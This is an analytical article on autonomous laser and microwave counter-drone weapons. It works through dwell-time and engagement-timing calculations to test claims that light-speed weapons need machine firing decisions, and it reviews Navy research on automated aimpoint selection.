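# Autonomous directed-energy weapons and the case for machine-speed decisions

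## Directed-energy weapons and what makes one autonomous

A directed-energy weapon harms its target with focused electromagnetic energy instead of a projectile. Armed forces are developing two main kinds. A high-energy laser burns or breaks one target at a time with a narrow beam of light, usually at a power of tens to hundreds of kilowatts. A high-power microwave weapon disrupts or destroys electronics with radio-frequency energy, often in many targets at once. Both kinds of energy travel at the speed of light, crossing three kilometres in ten microseconds, during which a drone flying at 50 metres a second moves half a millimetre.

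Advocates of these weapons often argue that because the beam travels so fast, a machine rather than a person must decide when to fire. This may be true of some weapons, but the argument treats several separate ideas as one. Testing it requires knowing what the beam does when it reaches the target and what else has to happen before and after the shot.

Ellis (2015), in *Directed-Energy Weapons*, described the weapons as having "a history of overpromise and underperformance", with large American laser programmes for missile defence that never produced a usable weapon. In late 2026 the field consists mostly of prototypes and small deployments, usually aimed at drones. In January the US Defense Department still had no known directed-energy programme of record (a formally approved and funded purchase), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). In September the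 Army ordered more than 26 lasers for $464.8 million, and Bernstein (2026), in *US Army targets 2028 for first high-energy laser counter-drone weapons*, reported that the first could be ready for use by early 2028. The Pentagon has also picked three lasers and a microwave weapon for a counter-drone pilot at US bases, according to Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases*. It plans a live-fire trial of seven lasers for mid-December, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Invites Seven Industry Teams to Directed Energy Shoot-Off at Dugway* (2026). Evidence from combat is thin, and *Light speed weapons?*, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute in April 2026, found no formal confirmation that lasers or microwave weapons had been used in the war in Iran by late March. Brigadier General Matthew Ross, who directs the Pentagon's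 counter-drone task force, told DefenseScoop in August that the science works and that the military still has to learn how to use it in operations.

### How each weapon harms its target

A laser damages a target by heating it, which takes time even though the light arrives at once. The damage depends on the energy delivered, which is the power reaching the target multiplied by the dwell time, the time the beam stays on one spot. That spot is called the aimpoint. A beam that puts 20 kilowatts on the aimpoint for five seconds delivers 100 kilojoules. At half the power, the same damage takes at least ten seconds, and usually more, because the material loses heat during that time. GAO's *Directed Energy Weapons* (2023), a report by the US Congress's audit office, puts the time a laser needs to cut through steel or aluminium at "a matter of seconds".

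The laser power needed for a given target is still disputed. According to the Congressional Research Service, some analysts think that about 100 kilowatts could counter drones, small boats and mortar rounds, and that about 300 kilowatts could counter cruise missiles flying across the laser's view rather than straight at it. Ballistic missiles might take a megawatt.

Microwaves harm a target by overwhelming its electronics, including circuit boards, power systems and sensors. Their beam is also far wider than a laser's. Any beam spreads by an angle of roughly its wavelength divided by the width of the mirror or antenna that sends it, and GAO gives microwave wavelengths as 10,000 times longer than those of lasers. Light with a wavelength of one micrometre, sent from a mirror 30 centimetres across, spreads by about a centimetre over three kilometres. A microwave with a wavelength of one centimetre,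 sent from an antenna of the same width, spreads by about 100 metres over that distance. In practice, air widens the laser's spot and microwave weapons can use bigger antennas, but the microwave beam is still much wider.

A microwave weapon's wide beam can hit a whole formation at once, while a laser must hit its targets one by one. *The Pentagon is testing lasers and microwaves to stop drone swarms* (Scoles) describes a June 2026 test at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, where a microwave prototype brought down all twelve drones it was fired at. A British radio-wave weapon had earlier hit several drones at once with near-instant effect, according to a government statement reported in *In first, British Army uses radio-wave weapon to knock out drone swarm* (Ruitenberg, 2025). But a microwave beam affects everything in the area, friend or foe, as GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2023)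 warns.

### Dazzling a sensor and destroying a target

Both weapons can be used without destroying the target. A laser can dazzle a camera or other sensor, flooding it with so much light that it cannot see. The sensor usually recovers once the glare stops. To destroy a target, the laser has to heat one spot enough to melt or burn through it, and that damage is permanent.

*Directed Energy Weapons Are Real . . . And Disruptive* (Obering, 2020), by a retired general who once ran the US Missile Defense Agency, lists four effects of microwave weapons in order of increasing severity. To "deny" is to cause malfunctions that stop when the beam is gone. To "degrade" is to lock up the electronics, so that someone has to restart them and perhaps make minor repairs. To "damage" is to burn out components, and to "destroy" is to do enough harm that the owner must replace the whole system.

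The difference between dazzling and destroying a target matters for who decides to fire, because the effect of dazzling the wrong object is usually temporary, while burning a hole in it does lasting damage. But the line between the two depends partly on dose, since the effect grows with time on target and shrinks with distance. According to figures quoted by ASPI, the Australian Apollo laser can blind optical sensors out to 15 kilometres but destroy a target only within three. A dazzled drone may also keep flying, which can make it harder for the defender to tell whether the shot worked.

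### The steps of an engagement

Firing is one step in a longer sequence. An engagement runs from detecting a target to confirming that the weapon has stopped it, and then the defender turns to whatever is next. For a drone approaching a base, the steps go like this:

1. Detect. A radar, camera or radio receiver registers an object in the air.
2. Track. Software joins repeated detections into a path and estimates speed and heading.
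3. Identify. The defender works out what the object is, whose it is and whether it is a threat.
4. Choose a weapon. A laser suits a single drone in clear air; fog or a crowd of drones may favour microwaves, a gun or a missile.
5. Authorise. Someone gives permission to fire at this target, or a rule that people set beforehand gives it for them. Beam-path clearance, the check that no aircraft, satellite or person lies in or behind the beam, belongs before this point.
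6. Aim. A laser settles on its aimpoint and follows it. A microwave weapon only has to face the right patch of sky.
7. Fire. The laser holds for its dwell time, and the microwave weapon sends its burst.
8. Assess. The defender checks whether the drone has crashed, turned away or carried on.
9. Move to the next target. The weapon swings round, and the sequence resumes at whichever step that target has reached.

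Some of these steps overlap in practice. Tracking never really stops, and a crew can identify a second drone while the beam is still on the first.

Light speed shortens only the flight time between firing and arrival. An interceptor missile averaging one kilometre a second needs three seconds to cover three kilometres, so its crew has to launch three seconds before impact. A laser crew can use those seconds for something else, though the dwell time, during which the beam must stay on the target to damage it, takes up some or all of them. By itself, then, a faster weapon gives people more time to decide. An argument that it gives them less time needs a further premise about the target or the number of targets.

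### Who selects and who engages

"Autonomous weapon" has no settled meaning, and people routinely confuse related categories, as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* noted in July 2026. The definitions in the US directive on autonomous weapons are the most useful for judging whether a laser weapon is autonomous. They depend on what the operator does and, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) points out, very little on how sophisticated the technology is.

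DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the American definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon selects and engages targets on its own while an operator watches and can stop it. The American definition counts this last kind as autonomous because it can fire without any action by the operator.

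The same laser, with the same mirrors and tracking software, can fall under any of these headings. If the software detects and tracks a drone and shows it on a screen, but the laser fires only after an operator picks that drone and approves the shot, the weapon is semi-autonomous. If one setting is changed so that the software picks the drone and fires unless the operator presses a stop button, it becomes an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. If the operator then walks away from the screen, it is autonomous without supervision. Autonomy does not require sophisticated software. A turret that fired at anything crossing a line in the sky would also be autonomous.

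A weapon can therefore automate nearly everything, including aiming, and still leave the decision to fire to a person. Militaries have long used weapons that work this way. With a "fire and forget" missile, the operator chooses the target and the missile steers itself there, and the Congressional Research Service gives such missiles as an example of semi-autonomous weapons. Lasers can work the same way. GAO lists sensors that identify and track targets, and software that helps find the aimpoint, among the ordinary components of a high-energy laser. It also notes that the Airborne Laser, an earlier chemical laser, needed 15 to 18 operators, whereas one person can run a modern solid-state laser. The smaller crew reflects the change in laser type as much as any automation, and the remaining operator may still authorise fire.

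During the June demonstration at White Sands, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth took control of a laser and brought down a drone with it, Scoles reports. A visiting cabinet secretary is not a trained gunner, so the software presumably held the beam on the drone while he gave the command.

### Three readings of the machine-speed claim

Obering makes a typical version of the claim. He led directed-energy work at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton when he wrote it, so he had a commercial interest in the subject. He argued that "very short engagement timelines will likely necessitate the incorporation of artificial intelligence capabilities" if the United States is to exploit weapons that act at light speed. The sentence, which closes a list of ten recommendations, gives no figure in seconds and doesn't specify which steps of the engagement the artificial intelligence would take over. Obering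 is referring there to hypersonic missiles, which fly at five times the speed of sound or more, so the timeline is short because of the target's speed, not the beam's. Elsewhere in the article, he says the beam's speed makes targeting and tracking easier.

The claim that these weapons need machine-speed decisions could mean that people are too slow to aim them. A laser has to keep a small spot on the same part of a moving, shaking object for seconds, and corrections by hand would come too late. In this sense the claim is very likely true, but it does little to show who should decide to fire, because software already does the aiming in a semi-autonomous weapon.

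A second meaning is that people are too slow to authorise firing, which would change when or how that decision is made. Whether they are too slow depends on the time between identifying the target and the last moment at which firing still helps, and this varies with the weapon and the target. A drone at 50 metres a second takes a minute to cross the last three kilometres to a base. A missile at five times the speed of sound takes under two seconds, which is hardly enough for a person to read a screen, let alone weigh a decision. The beam is equally fast in both cases. If the claim holds for the missile, a person would have to give permission earlier, for a defined set of targets or circumstances, or else let the weapon fire on its own.

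An operator might have ample time to decide on any one drone and still fall behind in a saturation attack, where more targets arrive together than the defence can handle one by one. According to ASPI, Apollo was designed to disable more than 20 drones a minute, or one in less than three seconds. An operator who took ten seconds over each approval would leave most of that capacity unused. Microwave weapons can require fewer decisions because a single one can cover a dozen drones, but it also covers any friendly electronics in the beam. With a slower laser, the approval time may not matter. If the laser needs ten seconds per drone, the operator can approve the next target while the beam is still on the current one.

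## How to work out the time available for a decision

The time a person has to authorise a laser shot depends on five quantities: the target's speed, the distance at which sensors first detect it, the distance at which the laser can start to damage it, the closest it can safely come, and the dwell time. The calculation needs only school physics, but armed forces keep most of the inputs secret, so a public estimate has to start from round, assumed numbers and check them against the few published ones.

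### The dwell formula

The dwell time is the energy it takes to damage each unit of the target's surface, divided by the power arriving on that unit of surface:

dwell time = damage energy per unit area ÷ delivered power per unit area

Suppose that 60% of a 50-kilowatt laser's light gets through the air and lands in a spot 10 centimetres across, and that damaging the target takes 2 kilojoules per square centimetre.

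- Power reaching the target: 50 kW × 0.6 = 30 kW
- Area of the spot: π × (5 cm)² ≈ 79 cm²
- Power per unit area: 30,000 W ÷ 79 cm² ≈ 380 W per cm²
- Dwell time: 2,000 J per cm² ÷ 380 W per cm² ≈ 5 seconds

The power is realistic. Boyd's *What are high-energy laser weapons, and how do they work?* (2024) describes 50-kilowatt lasers on US Army Stryker vehicles and a 60-kilowatt laser on the destroyer USS Preble. Five seconds is also about right for a small drone, judging by public sources. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Laser Focusing Defense Capabilities* reports that lasers of 20 to 50 kilowatts disable small drones "within seconds". Taylor's master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *Counter-Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Study* (2021), quotes an earlier estimate that destroying a drone takes 44.4 kilojoules. A beam delivering 30 kilowatts would supply that in a second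 and a half, so five seconds may be longer than a flimsy target requires. Five seconds is probably too short for a tough target, since the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Directed Energy Futures 2060* (2021) allows several seconds for lasers of hundreds of kilowatts to break metal or other hardened materials.

Distance changes the answer more than anything else in the formula. A beam spreads as it travels. If doubling the range doubles the width of the spot, the same power covers four times the area, so each square centimetre gets a quarter of the power and the dwell time rises from 5 seconds to about 21. The air also weakens the beam. If 60% of the light survives the original range, 60% of that, or 36%, survives double the range, and the dwell time reaches 35 seconds. Dwell time also climbed steeply with range in Taylor's simulation of a 100-kilowatt shipboard laser.

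A quoted dwell time therefore means little without a distance, and it is more useful if the weather conditions are also given. Laser Wars' *The Myth of the ‘Infinite Magazine’* points out that a laser that needs three seconds on a drone in clear air may need significantly longer in haze.

### What the speed of light is worth

Light covers 5 kilometres in about 17 microseconds. An interceptor missile averaging 1,000 metres a second takes 5 seconds, and in that time a drone flying at 50 metres a second moves 250 metres.

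Suppose a crew has to stop a single target by the time it is 5 kilometres away. A missile crew must decide in time to launch 5 seconds before that moment. A laser crew only has to allow for the dwell. With a dwell of 2 seconds, it can watch the target for 3 seconds longer than the missile crew. With a dwell of 5 seconds, the two crews have the same deadline. With a longer dwell, the laser crew has to decide first, because of the slow heating of the target rather than the speed of the beam.

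A laser operator can also end an attack partway through by switching off the beam. One second into a five-second dwell, the aimpoint has received a fifth of the energy needed to damage it. Missiles are harder to recall in flight, and some cannot be recalled.

The Air Force Research Laboratory, which is not opposed to these weapons, calls an analysis based only on light's travel time "potentially very misleading". Finding, tracking and targeting come before firing, and the laboratory says these steps currently take seconds at the fastest.

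A laser's short range puts time pressure on its crew. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Shipboard Lasers* (2026) gives shipboard lasers a range of about one mile, perhaps growing to a few miles, while many interceptor missiles reach tens of kilometres. A target therefore enters a laser's range later than a missile's and spends less time within it. But the crew can begin deciding as soon as its sensors detect the target, which may be well before the beam can do any damage. The time before the target comes into range and the time it spends in range need to be calculated separately, and arguments for machine-speed decisions often count only the time in range.

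### A drone raid

Suppose a group of drones approaches a base at 50 metres a second. The laser can damage them from 5 kilometres away, and the base needs them stopped by the time they are 1 kilometre away. They cross those 4 kilometres in 80 seconds. The laser must stay on each drone for 5 seconds, known as the dwell time, and the crew then needs 2 seconds to assess the result and swing the laser to the next drone. For simplicity, this example keeps the dwell time constant, although it would shrink as the drones came closer. The clock starts when the drones cross the 5-kilometre line, and a drone counts as stopped once its full 7-second cycle is complete.

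If a machine needs half a second to decide on each drone before firing, each drone takes 7.5 seconds in total and the laser stops 10 of them.

If a person takes 10 seconds over each approval, and the laser sits idle meanwhile, every drone costs 17 seconds. The laser stops 4.

The operator can instead work on the next drone while the laser fires at the current one. The operator then gives the first approval after 10 seconds and another every 10 seconds after that, which is enough for 7 drones.

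Finally, a person might give a single approval covering the whole raid before it reaches the 5-kilometre line. Decisions then take none of the 80 seconds, and the laser stops 11.

The laser can stop at most eleven drones, because 80 seconds holds only eleven 7-second cycles. A machine could also reach that limit by deciding ahead, but a twelfth drone gets through whether a person or a machine decides. The Congressional Research Service describes the same limit on a laser's usefulness in a saturation attack and suggests more lasers as the remedy.

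Half the gap between 4 drones and 10, then, comes from leaving the laser idle while the operator thinks. Sharing the work with a second operator would close the other half. If each operator takes 10 seconds per drone, together they approve targets faster than the laser can engage them, and it stops 10.

Starting earlier helps even more. If the base detects the drones at 10 kilometres, they take another 100 seconds to come within range, and one operator can approve ten of them individually before the first shot. The eleventh approval comes while the laser is firing, so a person approving every target achieves the full 11. But the laser might not reach a drone until more than a minute after the operator approved it, and by then the drone may have turned away or a friendly helicopter may have flown behind it. The operator would therefore need a quick way to cancel an approval.

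The calculation is different for high-power microwave weapons, which typically disrupt electronics in microseconds to milliseconds, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. A weapon like the one that brought down twelve drones at White Sands needs one decision for the group, so a 10-second approval uses an eighth of the 80 seconds. But its operator has to judge what else is in the beam, which may take longer than judging one drone.

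### How long an approval takes

All the human figures above depend on the assumed 10 seconds. The best public evidence on that figure comes from the destroyer USS Carney, which spent months in the Red Sea shooting down Houthi missiles and drones launched from Yemen. Its commander, Jeremy Robertson, told reporters that dealing with an anti-ship ballistic missile took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" from start to finish. According to *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles* (Nieberg, 2024), the crew had to establish in that time whether the missile was inbound, whether their weapons could reach it and whether any sailors were on deck.

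The figure of 9 to 20 seconds is one officer's recollection, and it concerns interceptors and guns rather than lasers. Military Times' *Inside the USS Carney's harrowing and unprecedented deployment* (2024) quotes Robertson as saying that the sailors carried out "pre-planned responses", so they probably spent most of that time matching events to an existing plan. A crew weighing an unfamiliar case would presumably need longer.

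Engineers use similar values when they model air defence. Boord and Hoffman's textbook *Missile Defense Problem* uses a reaction time of 10 seconds in one example, during which a missile at the speed of sound travels 3.43 kilometres. The National Academies' *Review and Evaluation of the Air Force Hypersonic Technology Program* (1998) assumes 8 seconds for a hypothetical surface-to-air missile system. Both figures are modelling inputs for a whole system, including people and machinery, and not measurements of how quickly operators respond.

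Ten seconds is therefore plausible, and towards the quick end of what Robertson described. At 20 seconds per approval, the operator in the drone raid stops only 2 drones if the laser waits for each approval, and 3 if the operator assesses the next drone while the laser fires. At 3 seconds, those numbers rise to 8 and the full 11. Approving a shot at a drone could take more or less than 10 seconds. Drones are slower than ballistic missiles, which leaves more time to look, but they are small and easily mistaken for something else. Once an operator has identified the first few in a formation, the rest may take only a glance.

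Companies and researchers who stress the human bottleneck tend not to measure it. Lockheed Martin's counter-drone director says in the company's *C-UAS Challenge* article that defenders facing a swarm "might only have seconds between each critical decision". A 7-second cycle supports this, though his company is also developing software that would help make those decisions. Taylor warns that human speed can be "a severe bottleneck" in a swarm attack, but the thesis's simulation leaves out detection and identification time and has no operator who must approve each shot, so its results concern only the laser and the attackers.

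### Changing the assumptions

The table gives the number of drones stopped when one assumption changes and the others stay as they were.

| Change | Machine decides, 0.5 s each | Person approves each, laser waits | Person approves each, overlapping with fire | One group approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Drones fly at 80 m/s | 6 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Sensors first detect the drones at 3 km | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
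| Moving and assessing take 5 s | 7 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Dwell of 10 s | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Dwell of 2 s | 17 | 5 | 7 | 20 |

The faster drones come from Taylor, whose simulated attackers fly at 80 metres a second. They hurt every method in roughly the same proportion.

Late detection shortens the raid and, worse, removes the period in which a person could have decided beforehand. A person now has to approve fire at the group after the drones appear, within the 40 seconds that remain, and the laser stops 4 drones when it could have stopped 5. Approving a category of target in advance, such as any drone approaching from a certain direction on a certain night, saves that time, but the person then authorises fire at objects that nobody has yet seen.

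Attackers from several directions make the laser swing further between shots. The turret in Taylor's model turns 90 degrees a second, so reversing direction takes 2 seconds, and attackers spread over a wide angle did better against it than tightly bunched ones. The Congressional Research Service allows "several seconds" for moving to a new target. If moving and assessing take 5 seconds in all, the machine drops from 10 drones to 7. The operator who overlaps approvals with firing still manages 7, because the laser is now no faster than the person. (A raid from all sides also divides the operator's attention, which might push the 10 seconds up.)

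As the last two rows show, when haze or a tougher target lengthens the dwell, the weapon acting alone stops only one more drone than it would with an operator approving each target. A more powerful laser shortens the dwell and widens that gap. With a dwell of 2 seconds, the weapon could stop 20 drones alone, while an operator approving them one at a time would stop 7. The case for removing individual approvals from the firing sequence therefore gets stronger as lasers improve, and is weakest for the lasers that armed forces have now. Advertised rates such as the Australian Apollo laser's 20 drones a minute depend on a short dwell.

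Mixed traffic needs a separate calculation. If half the objects on the screen are friendly or civilian and the operator spends 10 seconds on each of them as well, half of the decisions are refusals, and the laser stops only 3 or 4 drones even with overlapping. A machine that spends half a second on each object still stops 10. Group approval hardly works unless the operator can first separate the hostile drones from everything else.

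The calculation puts a person furthest behind a machine in mixed traffic, but it assumes that every decision is correct, and mistakes are most likely in a crowded sky. People make them too. CBS News reported that the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistakenly fired on an American F/A-18 fighter in the Red Sea. A retired US Navy captain said in TWZ's *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* that the intensity in a ship's combat centre rises with the number of aircraft around it. Spending longer on each object lets more drones through, but spending less time puts friendly aircraft at risk, which a count of drones stopped doesn't measure.

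### A sea-skimming missile

Some anti-ship missiles fly a few metres above the water so that the curve of the Earth hides them for as long as possible. A radar 20 metres up can see a missile at a height of 5 metres from about 27 kilometres away. Military Wiki's *Sea skimming* gives a detection range of 28 to 46 kilometres and a warning time of 25 to 60 seconds, so 27 kilometres is a slightly cautious estimate.

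Suppose the ship's laser can damage the missile only in the last 5 kilometres. The table compares a missile just below the speed of sound with one at nearly three times that speed.

| | 300 m/s | 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From detection at 27 km to laser range at 5 km | 73 s | 24 s |
| From 5 km to the ship | 17 s | 5.6 s |
| Five-second dwells that fit | 2 | 1 |

These speeds are close to those of real weapons. According to the naval website Station HYPO, the subsonic Exocet missiles that struck the frigate USS Stark took almost two minutes to cover 20 nautical miles, a speed of a little over 300 metres a second. It estimates that a Russian Kalibr missile would cover the same distance in 45 seconds, at about 820 metres a second.

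A five-second dwell is an optimistic assumption here. The 50-kilowatt weapon from the drone example would probably need far longer against a cruise missile, and the Navy hopes to put lasers of 300 or 600 kilowatts on a planned class of battleship. *Laser Trailblazer* (Duffie, 2022) describes a February 2022 test in which a Navy laser on the ground disabled a passing drone that stood in for a subsonic cruise missile. A missile heading for the ship that carries the laser is harder to disable, because the beam keeps heating the same column of air and loses focus. The Congressional Research Service notes that most laser tests have used crossing targets.

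Even so, in both columns one person has time to authorise fire at one missile. A crew that needed 20 seconds, the slow end of Robertson's range, would finish 53 seconds before the slower missile came within the laser's reach and 4 seconds before the faster one did. The laser would then open fire when the missile came within reach.

An operator who waited until then to start deciding would be too late. In the last 5 kilometres, the laser has time for one five-second dwell on the faster missile, with about half a second left over. The dwell would end with the missile 500 metres from the ship, and the wreckage might well still hit. Stopping the missile a kilometre out would leave only 4.4 seconds of firing time, which is too short for the dwell. The ship would then need a stronger laser or a different weapon, because even an instant decision would not leave enough time to fire.

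Late detection can leave a person too little time to decide. Near a coast, radar picks up reflections from the land, and Ousborne, writing about ship defence, warned that this clutter together with sea-skimming missiles could overburden many existing sensors. The National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) likewise cautions that sensors may not detect such missiles until they are very close. If a missile first appears at 10 kilometres and travels at 300 metres a second, the crew has 17 seconds before it comes within the laser's range, which is enough for most of the span Robertson gave. At 900 metres a second, the crew has 5.6 seconds. A crew that took 9 seconds would start firing about 2 seconds before impact, too late for the dwell. At that speed, the beam would start in time only if a machine made the decision or someone had given permission before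 the missile appeared.

The distance at which per-shot approval stops working follows from a short formula:

detection distance needed = laser range + (target speed × decision time)

To allow 10 seconds for a decision, a ship must detect a missile travelling at 900 metres a second when it is at least 14 kilometres away. Allowing 20 seconds raises that distance to 23 kilometres. A ship receiving radar data from an aircraft overhead, which can see beyond the horizon, could easily detect the missile at either distance, but a ship alone in a cluttered strait might not.

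When several missiles arrive at once, the laser runs out of time before the operator does. If four of the slower kind arrive together, an operator who takes 10 seconds over each can approve them all with half a minute to spare, but the laser then has time for only two. If two of the faster kind arrive together, the laser has time for only one. Mixed traffic should cause less trouble than in the drone raid, at least for the fast missile, because little else flies at 900 metres a second just above the waves.

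The Air Force Research Laboratory calculates that a missile travelling at five times the speed of sound covers a kilometre in just over half a second. It would cross the last 5 kilometres in about 3 seconds, less than one dwell of the assumed laser. The laboratory thinks that lasers of hundreds of megawatts could shorten engagements to milliseconds, but it expects them by 2060 only if the technology advances at the optimistic end of its forecasts. With such a laser, the main delay would be the seconds a person needs to decide.

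## Tracking and aiming, which people are too slow to do

A drone flying across a laser's view at 50 metres a second moves 5 centimetres in a millisecond. From 5 kilometres away, that distance spans an angle of 10 microradians, about a thirtieth of the smallest detail a person with normal eyesight can make out. If the beam stays still, a spot 10 centimetres across slides completely off the aimpoint in two milliseconds. A person needs about a fifth of a second to react to something they see, and by then the drone has moved 10 metres.

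Reaction time slightly overstates the problem, because people can anticipate steady movement. The drone crosses the view at little more than half a degree a second, which is slow enough to follow with binoculars. Following it to within 10 microradians is much harder. A vibration that tips the laser by a thousandth of a degree shifts the spot by 9 centimetres at that range. Gusts also push the drone about, and turbulent air bends the light. These disturbances come many times a second and without warning, so nobody can correct for them by hand.

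Poor aim also lengthens the dwell time. If the spot wanders over a patch twice its own width, the dwell time quadruples from 5 seconds to 20. In the earlier drone raid, an autonomous laser with a half-second decision time would then stop 3 drones instead of 10.

The argument that people are too slow to aim applies to lasers but hardly to high-power microwave weapons, because their beams are wide. A drone takes a second to fly from the middle of a 100-metre beam to its edge. Even with a 10-metre beam it takes a tenth of a second, which is far longer than a laser allows.

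### From the radar to the mirror

The Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university in California, describes a typical engagement in *NPS Develops AI Solution to Automate Drone Defense with High Energy Lasers* (2025). Radar detects the drone and passes its position to the laser. If the radar is accurate to half a degree either way, a drone 5 kilometres away could be anywhere in a region almost 90 metres across, and the laser's telescope has such a narrow view that it could easily miss it. A heat-sensing camera with a wide view therefore finds the drone first, and a motorised mount turns the camera and telescope together until the drone appears in the telescope. Fast-steering mirrors, which tilt by tiny amounts very quickly, then make the fine corrections that the heavy mount is too slow to make.

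Those corrections run in what engineers call a servo loop. A camera measures how far the line of sight has drifted from the target, a computer works out the tilt that would cancel the drift, the mirror moves, and the camera measures again. Almost all the delay comes from the camera and computer, not from the light's travel time. With a camera that takes 100 pictures a second, the drone moves half a metre between pictures, so the software has to predict where it will be.

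Automatic tracking of this kind still left the operator much to do. The tracker on the school's equipment held the line of sight on the middle of the target, but an operator had to move the beam to the aimpoint and keep it there as the drone turned. Sailors did similar work on the USS Ponce, which carried a 30-kilowatt laser from 2014 to 2017. A Navy photograph shows a sailor aiming the laser at a drone with a handheld controller.

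Steering by hand works better for keeping the beam on the aimpoint than for following the drone, because the aimpoint moves relative to the drone's centre much more slowly than the drone itself moves. If a drone turns at 10 degrees a second, a spot two metres from its centre shifts by up to 35 centimetres a second. An operator half a second behind would be about 17 centimetres off, enough to miss a 10-centimetre aimpoint but not the drone. The laser might still disable the drone eventually, after heating a lot of metal outside the aimpoint.

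### Teaching software to find the aimpoint

Before firing, the operator has to compare the picture on the screen with reference images, decide what type of drone it is, work out which way it is facing and find the aimpoint. The Naval Postgraduate School and its partners set out to automate four tasks:

- target classification, which means naming the type of drone;
- pose estimation, which means working out its orientation;
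- aimpoint selection;
- aimpoint maintenance, which means keeping the beam on that spot as the drone moves.

The tasks depend on one another. Heath (2022), in *TARGET POSE ESTIMATION VIA DEEP LEARNING FOR MILITARY SYSTEMS*, trained a neural network to find a drone's landmarks in a flat image. Matching those landmarks to a three-dimensional model of the drone gives its orientation, which is then used to locate the aimpoint in the image. The software must identify the type of drone to use the right model.

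The Naval Postgraduate School did the work indoors, on a test bed that it says cost $3 million. The test bed has a 30-centimetre telescope and a heat-sensing camera like those of a shipboard laser. Researchers put a small titanium model of a Reaper, a large American military drone, on a motorised stand and used a curved mirror to make it look to the telescope like a full-sized aircraft about 5 kilometres away. They recorded 77,077 images of it in many orientations, each labelled with the model's roll, pitch and yaw. Lockheed Martin supplied another 100,000 computer-generated images.

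*Target Pose Estimation Using Deep Learning* (Nwokogba, 2023) reports the same number of test-bed images, but 600,000 synthetic images and six types of drone. Those figures would be consistent with 100,000 synthetic images per type, so the school's article may describe only the Reaper images.

The researchers trained one model on the synthetic images, another on the test-bed images and a third on both. The model trained only on test-bed images made the smallest errors. The school calls the test-bed images "real-world", but they are photographs of a miniature in a box. Its article doesn't say which images the researchers used to compare the models. If those also came from the test bed, the model trained only on test-bed images had an advantage.

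The article gives no error figure either, but a smaller, earlier experiment at the school does. Researchers trained a network on 1,684 images of a model drone and tested it on 421 others. The typical (root-mean-square) error was 6.5 degrees in pitch, 2.7 in roll and 2.5 in yaw. Adding a filter that combined each estimate with a prediction of how the drone would be turning cut the errors to between 1.2 and 1.5 degrees. For an aimpoint two metres from the drone's centre, an error of 6.5 degrees can put the beam 23 centimetres off, while an error of 1.5 degrees puts it about 5 centimetres off. A 10-centimetre spot would therefore miss the aimpoint without the filter but mostly hit it with the filter. However, every image in the experiment had a plain black background and no turbulence.

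Some of the remaining errors are much larger than a few degrees. In infrared, a distant drone is little more than a silhouette, so one flying towards the laser can look the same as one flying away. The left and right wings are also easy to confuse. Nwokogba found that a network made this mistake even though it otherwise estimated pose well. Gaines (2024), in *UTILIZING THE HRNET ALGORITHM FOR AIMPOINT SELECTION AND POSE ESTIMATION*, found the same fault in a network that located the landmarks accurately, and reduced it by filtering the results afterwards. The school's other remedy is to use radar, which can show whether the drone is approaching or leaving. In training, however, the researchers simulated the radar readings from the correct answers they already had.

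Agrawal (2025), in *Application of AI for Automatic Aimpoint Selection for HEL*, tested how reliable the network's aimpoint predictions were by switching off random parts of the network and seeing how much the predictions changed. For a drone that was not in the training data, the errors were significantly larger and the predictions varied more. The software could therefore hand aiming back to the operator when its predictions vary widely.

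Correcting for the air seems to carry over to new drones more easily. Turbulence shifts and blurs the laser beam. Fast-steering mirrors correct the shift, and a mirror that can change shape corrects much of the blur, but it normally needs a separate sensor and a reference light. In *Deep Learning Wavefront Sensing from Object Scene for Directed Energy HEL Systems*, Herrera, Messina and Agrawal (2026) trained a network to estimate the blur from the drone's image alone, using 270,000 simulated pictures of a Reaper. The network did only slightly worse on the Mongoose, a drone that was not in the training images. This makes sense, because the air distorts every drone's image in much the same way, even though each type has its own shape. Herrera and colleagues tested the network only in simulation, which they acknowledge cannot fully capture real turbulence and sensor noise.

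### What the laboratory leaves out

Much of this research tested the software on images held back from the collection that trained it, usually a fifth of the total. That measures how well it handles new pictures of familiar drones in familiar conditions. Combat would add smoke, low sun, cluttered backgrounds and several drones crossing in front of one another. Agrawal, who leads the school's team, says of the first difficulty, "If we train on only clean pictures, it won't work."

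The researchers also never fired the laser during this work. A real beam heats the drone until it glows, smokes or loses parts, and any of these could change the silhouette that the software relies on. A system that finds the aimpoint on an intact drone might lose it during the dwell, once the beam starts to cause damage.

By February 2025, engineers at the Navy's weapons laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia, were running the school's model in real time in their own laser tracker. They planned to demonstrate automatic aimpoint selection that year and said they did not need to fire a laser to do so. HELEX, a laser mounted on a Marine Corps vehicle, already used the tracker.

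The time saved is the most important missing figure for the machine-speed argument. The school says that the manual steps can be slow, especially against a swarm, but gives no timings for operators or the software. Software very likely finds an aimpoint faster than a person comparing pictures. Whether it saves half a second or ten seconds per drone would make a large difference to the outcome of a raid.

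### The Dahlgren decision aid

Engineers at Dahlgren had already tried giving operators advice instead of automating their work. NSWC Dahlgren Division (2021) describes a study in which 26 service members operated a simulated high-energy laser. Ten took part at the laboratory before the pandemic, and 16 joined remotely after the lead engineer, Tyler Ferro, moved the simulation to ordinary Navy computers. A simulated decision aid suggested the next step in the engagement and showed the best aimpoint on each target. Ferro wanted to know how accurate such an aid must be before sailors trust it enough to leave it on.

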